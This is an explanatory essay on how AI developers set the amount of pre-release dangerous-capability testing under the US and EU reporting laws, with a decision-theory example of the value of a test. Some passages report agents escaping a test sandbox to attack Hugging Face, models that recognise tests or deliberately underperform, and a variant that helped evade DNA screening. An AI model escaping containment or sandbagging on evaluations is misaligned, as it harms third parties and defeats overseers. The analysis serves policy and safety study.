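# How AI developers decide how much dangerous-capability testing to run before release when results must be reported

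## What a developer chooses when it tests a model before release

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before they release a new one. Each has a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities it tests for, at what thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one. The developer publishes a system card with the model, describing its tests and its safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require further reports when a model is released. Having to report the results could lead a developer to test either more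 or less thoroughly.

Developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, because its abilities emerge from training. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, pointed out that a developer could end up with a model skilled in weapons design or cyber offence without having sought those skills. They distinguished tests of what a model can do from "alignment evaluations", which test whether it is inclined to use those abilities harmfully.

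### Testing the ability and testing the safeguards

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Testers work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as delaying release until it has dealt with the risk.

In biology the proxy is often a set of hard questions. The Virology Capabilities Test draws its questions from research and laboratory work and compares the model's answers with those of PhD-level experts. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an independent evaluator, OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. A cyber example is SRE-Bench, in which the model must work out the logic of a compiled program without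 seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 88.0% of these tasks at the first attempt, according to OpenAI figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Neither score measures harm, because answering a virologist's questions falls short of making a pathogen, and reading a program's logic is one part of an attack. Testers can use more realistic tests. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* describes RemoteExploitBench, whose targets include widely used business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks.

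Safeguard testing checks whether a user could use a dangerous ability in the released product. SecureBio tested several variants of one GPT-6.2 Astra checkpoint (a saved state of a model), including on a task that requires evading the screening DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. A variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while the three variants with production safeguards refused every request. The model had the ability, so safety in the released product depended on the refusals holding. A failure of the refusals would matter much less in the case of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 on running an influence campaign. Anthropic reports that the fully trained model refused, and that the "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic uses to see what the model can do when it does not refuse, remained well below the capability needed to run such an operation autonomously.

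### What "how much testing" consists of

A developer first chooses which capabilities to test. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including political strategy, persuasion and self-proliferation (a model's ability to break out of its environment and keep itself running). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability outside a developer's list can go unmeasured, however thoroughly the developer tests those on it. Developers also reduce testing by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk from the release remained low given its existing mitigations. This is a reasonable way to reduce testing, but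 the conclusion can be no more reliable than the assessment of the earlier model.

Within a category, the developer chooses the number of tasks and attempts. Some tests are small. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. In a test with 21 items marked right or wrong, each item would be worth nearly five percentage points. The number of attempts can affect the score just as much. On SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, so its failure rate fell from 12% to under 1%. An attacker can usually try again, so the higher figure is probably the relevant one for many threats.

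Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and repeated attempts. It can greatly change a test's results. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. Another team then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Newer models may need less of this help, but their results still depend on elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is really a claim about the "testing configuration". Testing at a fixed budget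 can also understate what systems can do or change their ranking, according to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026).

One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), ties the amount of effort it puts into elicitation to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers gave the framework 75% on this point. They wanted to know what resources the developer assumes attackers have and how much computing power it spends on fine-tuning. An outsider would need these details to judge whether the effort was adequate, and the developer still decides both.

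OpenAI runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities", according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can provide only a lower bound, because when a model fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have worked. They seem to be right, since reasoning effort is only one of the things testers can change to improve a model's performance. Others include tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning.

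The version of the model tested also matters, because a refusal can look like inability. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. It scored 78.3% on one test of biological risk knowledge, compared with 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training may hide. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for "High" capability. SecureBio instead leaves refused answers out of its knowledge scores.

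The developer also chooses who runs the tests. Its own staff have the deepest access and know the model best. Outsiders may be researchers with access to the model or auditors who give a judgement on its release. Much of the testing stays in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outside testers do not always agree, so the choice of tester can change what the developer has to report. According to the blogger thezvi's reading of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Sequitur Research found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities over the previous model, while SecureBio found some gains and some regressions.

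The time available for testing limits the developer's other choices, since testers with a week can try fewer tools and prompts than testers with two months. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing before release, including how long outsiders have access.

### One release, from internal use to system card

GPT-6.2 Astra's release is easy to follow because both OpenAI and an outside tester published dates. Testing starts well before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research inside sandboxes (closed computing environments), internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block even its own staff from using the model.

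SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One finding was that an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests to evade DNA screening when the separate classifiers that screen for dangerous biology were switched off. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI responded with an updated variant that again refused every request. SecureBio received new launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. In this case, testing led OpenAI to change a safeguard but not the model's underlying capability.

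OpenAI chose which variants SecureBio would see and when. It also offered suggestions on elicitation, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

Deciding whether to release a model takes judgement even when a developer has set risk thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may release a model at the "High" level once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The top level, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is roughly at the "Critical" level if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

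OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for two other categories, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Thezvi doubted that it deserved Critical in biology but was not confident that it didn't. Two careful developers could reach different classifications on evidence this mixed. OpenAI released the model and its system card on November 17. It chose what to include in the card, subject to the reporting laws, and has a separate governance framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

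### What a result tells the developer

To compare different amounts of testing, suppose that 100 models look alike to their developers before testing and that 10 of them are dangerous (the numbers are invented). The prior, which is the probability that a given model is dangerous before anyone sees a test result, is then 10%.

Now every developer runs the same test. Its sensitivity, the chance that it flags a dangerous model, is 80%, so it flags 8 of the 10. Its false-positive rate, the chance that it flags a harmless model, is 10%, so it also flags 9 of the other 90. A false positive can occur when a model completes the proxy task through a shortcut, or when the proxy is easier than the real act. Of the 17 flagged models, 8 are dangerous, so the posterior, the probability that a model is dangerous given its result, is 47%, up from 10% before the test. The other 83 developers get a null result,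 meaning that the dangerous capability did not appear. Two of their models are dangerous, so the posterior after a null result is about 2.4%.

Weaker elicitation lowers the test's sensitivity. If sensitivity drops to 40% and the false-positive rate stays the same, the test misses 6 dangerous models, and 87 developers get a null result. For those developers, the probability that their model is dangerous is 6 in 87, or about 7%, not far below the prior. A system card could report "we did not observe this capability" after either the stronger or the weaker test, and a reader who does not know what elicitation was used cannot tell which test was run.

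Null results may also be losing value. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

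A further round of testing takes money and time, and may delay the launch. Its results may lead the developer to strengthen a safeguard, narrow the release or postpone it. If no result could change the developer's plans, the test has little direct use to the developer. Under a reporting requirement, which is a legal duty to publish specified information or give it to an authority, the developer may also have to disclose what the test finds, and customers, regulators or courts may act on it. How much testing will a developer choose under such a duty, and is that more or less than it would choose without one?

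Few researchers have modeled how developers test AI when the law requires them to report the results, so much of the theory comes from the economics of product testing. In that literature, a seller decides whether to investigate the quality or safety of its product, and the law may require it to disclose what it finds. This theory fits AI imperfectly because the person at risk in it is usually the buyer, who can refuse to buy or insist on a lower price, while the victims of an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer.

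## What the reporting laws require of tests

For the most part, California's law and New York's, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers to report their dangerous-capability tests but not to run any. European Union law requires developers to run the tests and sets a standard for them. None of the three requires a regulator's approval before a release.

These duties are easy to confuse. *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online record of technology laws, labels California's law a "testing requirement", but the law doesn't name any test that a developer must run. The difference matters when a developer decides how much to test. A developer that only has to report results has less to report if it skips a test. One that has to run a test can still run a small one with weak elicitation, unless the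 law also sets a standard. If a regulator must approve the release, the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough.

For the largest developers, the duties are as follows:

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report tests | Yes, a public summary | Yes, a public summary | Yes, full results to the regulator |
| Run tests | Only those the developer's own framework promises | Only those the developer's own framework promises | Yes |
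| Meet a standard of testing | No | No | Yes, the "state of the art" |
| Obtain approval before release | No | No, but the developer must file a statement about itself | No |

### California

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California legislators had meanwhile passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the successor bill, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

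SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The duties that concern tests apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

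A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information meets the requirement. A smaller developer's report need only cover basics such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

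Deployment means making the model available to a third party, so even a release to a few chosen customers seems to require a report. Giving the model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not require one, so OpenAI could send SecureBio early variants of GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026 without having to publish a report on them at that point.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker who directs every step may therefore fall outside the definition, though developers' cyber tests measure much the same skills. Influence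 campaigns, which Anthropic tests for, are not on the list.

Within these limits, the developer largely decides how much to test. In its framework, it must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assessing models against them, and reviewing the results before deployment. SB 53 does not specify how many tasks to run, how long to test, or how much effort to put into elicitation. One developer could commit to two months of laboratory-style tests and another to a set of multiple-choice questions. The framework also describes how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

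A developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this class. The penalty may give a developer a reason to promise little. A developer can also change its framework without anyone's consent, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that found a promised test too slow could drop it before the next launch and explain why.

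SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This probably affects the wording of system cards. A developer that barely tested for biological risk would risk violating the law by writing that its model posed no such risk. It would be safer writing that it had observed no such risk, which readers can easily take to mean the same thing.

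The transparency report is mainly for the public. The developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. The state does not automatically receive a fuller version. However, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A developer that made no such assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it must describe in its framework how it assesses internal use.

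Outsiders would struggle to discover that a developer had skipped a promised test. The staff who assess these risks would be more likely to know, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation for reporting a violation to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause.

### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. It adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

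The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's rules on the transparency report almost word for word. By the time of deployment, a large developer must publish a report summarising the assessments it made under its own framework. New York therefore also leaves the amount of testing mostly to the developer.

The law does require more of the framework itself, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A promise to test for biological risks "where appropriate" would be harder to defend under this wording than under California's. But a developer could still meet the requirement by describing a weak test in detail.

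New York also gives its regulator more room to add to the rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. For instance, it could try to make developers publish how many attempts they gave a model at each task, or what tools the model had. But this power concerns reports, and the act does not clearly let the office order a test. The office must also agree before a developer can depart from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, a choice that California leaves to the developer.

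Under a provision that resembles a licence, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. The act does not list tests among the statement's contents, and it gives the office no express power to refuse a filing because a model looks dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to the text reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

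### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2025, requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The article does not define a state-of-the-art biology test, and most of the detail is in a code of practice.

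That code is voluntary, but the same article of the EU AI Act requires a developer that follows neither the code nor an equivalent European standard to show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Independent experts led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

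The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

A company that signs the code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It can't leave out biological risks, as an American developer might try to do. It must also look for other systemic risks.

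#### The standard for tests

The code requires testers to elicit the model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, better scaffolding and more computing power. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios. If the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, testing with a few simple prompts would not be enough. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The developer then has to describe its elicitation to the regulator. This would address one complaint outside reviewers made about the safety framework that tied elicitation to attackers' resources.

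Testers need adequate time, computing power and staff, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 weekdays from first access to final report. The shorter period alone would not show a breach, since the 20 days are an example and a developer's own staff may test for longer, but it suggests that following the code closely could slow some releases.

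Independent outside evaluators, who cannot depend on the developer financially or in management, must also test the model for each systemic risk. A developer can go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

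The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The new model's benchmark scores, for general ability and for the dangerous capability in question, can exceed the older model's only by minor amounts that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference between the models that could materially raise it. The older model normally needs to have gone through the full assessment, and the regulator must have its report. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can serve as the older model without meeting those conditions, but a new flagship model is unlikely to score as low.

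Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4.8, which it compared with a more capable model. The code's comparison is stricter because it requires fresh benchmark results. A developer that qualifies for the exception can skip outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, it can also skip the six-monthly update that the code otherwise requires for the developer's most capable models.

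#### The report and the decision

The developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time it places the model on the market. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately supplies an interim version and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The interim version must justify the decision to proceed with the release, but the full test results can come after the launch.

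The full report contains far more than an American transparency report. It includes all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with the scoring method, the elicitation method and any comparison with human performance. The developer must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and supply more if the AI Office asks. An official reading these samples could notice that a model had failed a task because of a software bug or a refusal. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

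The code still leaves each developer to define its own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. The developer must add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, but the code only requires an "appropriate" margin. The meaning of "state of the art" also depends partly on the industry, because the code defines it as going beyond "best practice", which means what developers of these models accept as best. That standard might fall if all of them tested less, though no single company can lower it by rewriting its framework.

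A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but it does not need the AI Office to approve that judgement. The Commission can afterwards fine a provider under Article 101 of the EU AI Act for infringing the Act, giving misleading information, or refusing a measure that the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, several hundred times the American penalty for a single violation.

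### Audits and voluntary commitments

The American laws rely on developers to follow their own frameworks, so outside checks matter. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to describe its use of outside assessors but do not require a full audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. An auditor could establish whether a developer had run the tests it promised, but could not make it run more if it had promised few and the law set no minimum.

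In California's 2025–26 legislative session, SB 813 proposed that private bodies, overseen by the state, verify AI developers' safety practices. AB 1405, from the same session, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct.

The White House Accord is a voluntary federal agreement that creates no legal duty to test or to report. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

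### A developer that ran no biology test

Suppose a large developer tests a new flagship model for cyberattack skills but not for help with biological weapons, then releases it. What must the developer's report say, and has the company broken the law?

In California, whether a developer may skip a biology test depends on its framework. If the framework promised the test, the developer has broken SB 53 by not running it, even if every sentence in its transparency report is true. The report has to summarise the assessments the developer made, but SB 53 does not expressly require a list of those it skipped, so a reader might have to compare the report with the framework to notice the gap. If the framework allowed the developer to rely on an earlier model's results, and it did so, the report would summarise the comparison with that model and the developer would probably have complied.

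A framework that doesn't mention biology is a harder case. The Attorney General could argue that it is defective, because a framework must explain how the developer identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the legal definition of that risk includes biological weapons. The developer could reply that SB 53 lets it choose its own thresholds. The wording supports the Attorney General somewhat better but doesn't settle the point. A developer with revenue below $500 million would avoid the argument, since its report need not mention tests.

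New York's law would not apply to a release in December 2026. After January 1, 2027, the analysis would be much the same as in California, though the words "in detail" would strengthen the case against the silent framework. The new office could also try to close the gap by requiring each report to name the risks the developer had not tested for.

In the EU, a developer that had signed the code would have broken its commitments to assess biological risk with state-of-the-art tests and give the AI Office the results. The exception for similar models wouldn't apply, because it depends on benchmark scores for the dangerous capability itself, and this developer has none.

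A developer that breaks the code does not automatically breach the AI Act, and could still try to show that it met Article 55 by other means. The code accepts a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out a systemic risk, and the developer of a very specialised model might make such an argument. The argument would be difficult to make for a general-purpose flagship model with no biology results, and a fine would be a real possibility.

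### Incidents during internal testing

The same laws require developers to report serious incidents, and a test can cause one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

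In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that American state law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. Three of them require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury, and the attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss.

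The remaining type of incident is one in which a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. It counts only if the model does this outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking on set tasks, so an attack on a real company was arguably outside its scope. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest requirement to meet would be increased catastrophic risk, because the breach was far removed from an event that kills dozens of people or causes a billion dollars in damage. Their reading seems sound, although a regulator could reasonably answer that an unplanned attack by escaped agents is itself evidence of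 higher risk.

Even a mandatory report might have contained little. California requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Neither California nor New York requires the report to explain how secure the sandbox was or how long the attack went unnoticed. California allows 15 days from discovery to report, and New York allows 72 hours.

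The EU code would probably have led to more reporting. Its incident rules apply throughout a model's life, including development, and cover serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, and an analysis of the causes later.

Arnold and Llerena want the states to lower the threshold for a basic report and include unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. They argue that a developer may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether deception occurred or catastrophic risk increased. Under the present definition, the developer has to answer those questions before it knows whether it must report, even though the report is meant to help answer them.

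## When a test result can change the release decision

American law mostly leaves developers to decide how much to test, so the amount depends on what a test is worth to them. Decision theory measures this by the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a test result instead of deciding without it. To calculate it, take the best expected payoff when the developer decides after the result, averaged over the results it might get, and subtract the best expected payoff when it decides now:

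value of information = Σ P(result) × (best expected payoff given that result) − (best expected payoff without a test)

If every possible result leads to the same action, the two terms are equal and the test has no value, however accurate it is. If nobody else acts on the result, the value can't fall below zero, because the developer can ignore a result it has no use for. But when the developer must report the result, others may act on it, and the value can then be negative.

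### An invented example

Suppose a developer can release a trained model with or without strong safeguards. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. Without strong safeguards, the developer earns 100 if the model is harmless and loses 300 if it is dangerous, through lawsuits, lost customers and emergency repairs. With them, the developer earns 70 either way, assuming the safeguards always work. The 30 difference from the harmless case covers the cost of running the safeguards and the revenue lost when customers leave because the model refuses legitimate requests.

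If the probability of danger is p, plain release has an expected payoff of 100 × (1 − p) − 300 × p, or 100 − 400p. This equals 70 when p is 7.5%. The developer does better with plain release below that probability and with safeguards above it.

If the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 5%, plain release is worth 80 on average and release with safeguards is worth 70. Without a test, the developer therefore chooses plain release and accepts a 5% chance of losing 300. A perfect test would catch every dangerous model, and the developer would then switch to safeguards and earn 70 instead of losing 300, a gain of 370. Since this happens 5% of the time, the perfect test is worth 18.5.

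The imperfect test from the earlier example of 100 models has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. At a prior of 5%, it correctly flags 4% of models and wrongly flags 9.5%. A flagged model therefore has a 30% chance of being dangerous, well above 7.5%, so the developer adds safeguards. After a null result, the chance is about 1.2%, so the developer releases the model without them.

Catching dangerous capabilities in 4% of models, at a gain of 370 each, is worth an average of 14.8 per model tested. Adding needless safeguards to 9.5% of models, at a loss of 30 each, takes away 2.85. The test is therefore worth 11.95, and the developer should run it if it costs less than that, including any launch delay. The developer is right to act on a flag even though most flagged models are harmless, because a missed danger is a much larger loss than a false alarm.

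The value of the test depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior probability of danger | Best choice without a test | Value of the imperfect test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Plain release | 0 | 1.85 |
| 5% | Plain release | 11.95 | 18.5 |
| 7.5% | Either | 19.4 | 27.75 |
| 15% | Safeguards | 11.85 | 25.5 |
| 30% | Safeguards | 0 | 21 |

The imperfect test has value only for priors between about 1% and 27%. It is most valuable at 7.5%, where the developer has no preference between the two kinds of release. Above that point, the developer would use safeguards by default, and the test is useful because a null result lets the developer drop them. So a commercially minded developer may want a test either to avoid a disaster or to avoid paying for precautions it doesn't need.

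Nobody can observe the prior, so two careful developers could put it at 3% and 30% for the same model. The first would value the test at about 6, and the second would value it at zero.

### When a test is worth nothing

A developer that is confident its model is safe gains little from an imperfect test. If it starts with a 0.5% probability that the model is dangerous, a flag raises that only to about 4%, so the developer would treat the flag as a probable false alarm and release the model anyway. OpenAI described similar confidence in its April 2025 framework, saying that until then it had been assured its models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because of their limitations. But that assurance came partly from earlier evaluations, so those tests had been useful. A real developer might also follow a flag with a better test instead of dismissing it, which would give the first test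 some value.

A test result also can't change the decision if the developer already thinks the model is likely enough to be dangerous. If the developer's prior probability of danger is 30%, a null result lowers it to almost 9%. That is still above the 7.5% threshold for using safeguards, so the developer uses them whatever the test finds.

A test is also useless if the developer has no alternative action. A developer that has no strong safeguards ready and will not postpone the launch will release the model as it stands, even if a perfect test shows that the model is dangerous. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group can, after a review, recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the protections. A result is useful to the extent that the company can still follow such advice.

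Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of this point for a company that has already deployed an AI agent and pays people to review its work. Evaluation reduces the company's losses only if its repairs depend on what the evaluation finds. If the company cannot repair the agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, it spends money on evaluation without reducing its losses.

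Being able to make more repairs can make evaluation less valuable. In one of their examples, an agent has two possible faults. Only one is real, and it causes a loss of 10 unless repaired. Each repair costs 1. A company that can make two repairs will make both and come out 8 ahead. Knowing which fault is real would save it one repair, so the information is worth 1. A company that can make only one repair has to guess, and comes out 4 ahead on average. With the information it would come out 9 ahead, so the information is worth 5. An AI developer that can cheaply apply every safeguard it has is in a similar position to the company that can make two repairs.

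Zhang and Esposito also studied a real evaluation program at micro1, a recruitment firm whose AI agent conducts job interviews. From late March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. The firm changed the live agent's behaviour only three times in that period, on April 12, July 16 and July 29. Critical failures peaked at about 6.3% of interviews around May 9, more than two months before the next change.

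Zhang and Esposito suggest that the firm had a greater shortage of repairs than of information. This is plausible, but they point out that a policy of bundling many fixes into a few releases would produce the same record. The failure rate had also begun to fall before July, and the firm's change log does not show why. No log entry cites a reviewer's finding, and code changes did not cluster in the days after reviewers finished a batch, though the timing test was too weak to rule out a connection. Because every part of the service was evaluated, the study cannot measure how much the program improved the agent.

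In one episode closer to pre-release testing, reviewers also scored a version that the firm was still developing, and their average overall rating of it fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9. The problems never reached the live agent. A useful pre-release test would have that result, but the records do not show whether the engineers acted on the ratings or on their own tests. An interview agent that freezes is a much smaller worry than a model that can help to make a weapon, and the study is useful here mainly because it separates finding a problem from fixing it.

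A result can also come too late to affect the launch. SecureBio's preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI 18 days before the launch, early enough for OpenAI to replace the variant that rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. If the findings had come after the launch, OpenAI could still have updated the model, because it runs on OpenAI's own servers, but users would have had access to that variant in the meantime. The EU code allows a developer to send full test results up to 15 business days late, but those results cannot affect the launch if they do not exist before it.

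A result can also be too old. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation of the interview agent, the firm could no longer have told whether the agent had changed as much as it did around the largest of the three updates. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks. A developer that tests an early version of a model and then keeps training it has a similar problem and may need to test again just before launch.

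### Acting without proof

A developer can also add safeguards by treating its model as having crossed a danger threshold without having shown that it has, which is called precautionary classification. This is a substitute for testing, since the developer spends money on safeguards that may be unnecessary instead of on finding out whether they are.

This trade improves as safeguards get cheaper. Suppose the developer in the example can reuse safeguards from an earlier model, so that release with safeguards is worth 90 instead of 70. At the same prior of 5%, a developer with no test would now release with safeguards, and the value of the imperfect test falls from 11.95 to 4.65. If release with safeguards is worth 96, the test is worth nothing. A developer that gets better at making safeguards may therefore have less reason to test whether a model needs them.

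As a precaution, Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections not only for a model that reaches a capability threshold, but also for one that Anthropic has not yet determined to be far enough below it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" protections, designed to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model required them. Under such a rule, a developer can use lighter safeguards if testing shows that the model is far enough below the threshold, but a developer willing to use the stronger ones can stop testing early.

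#### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It classified the system as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model past it.

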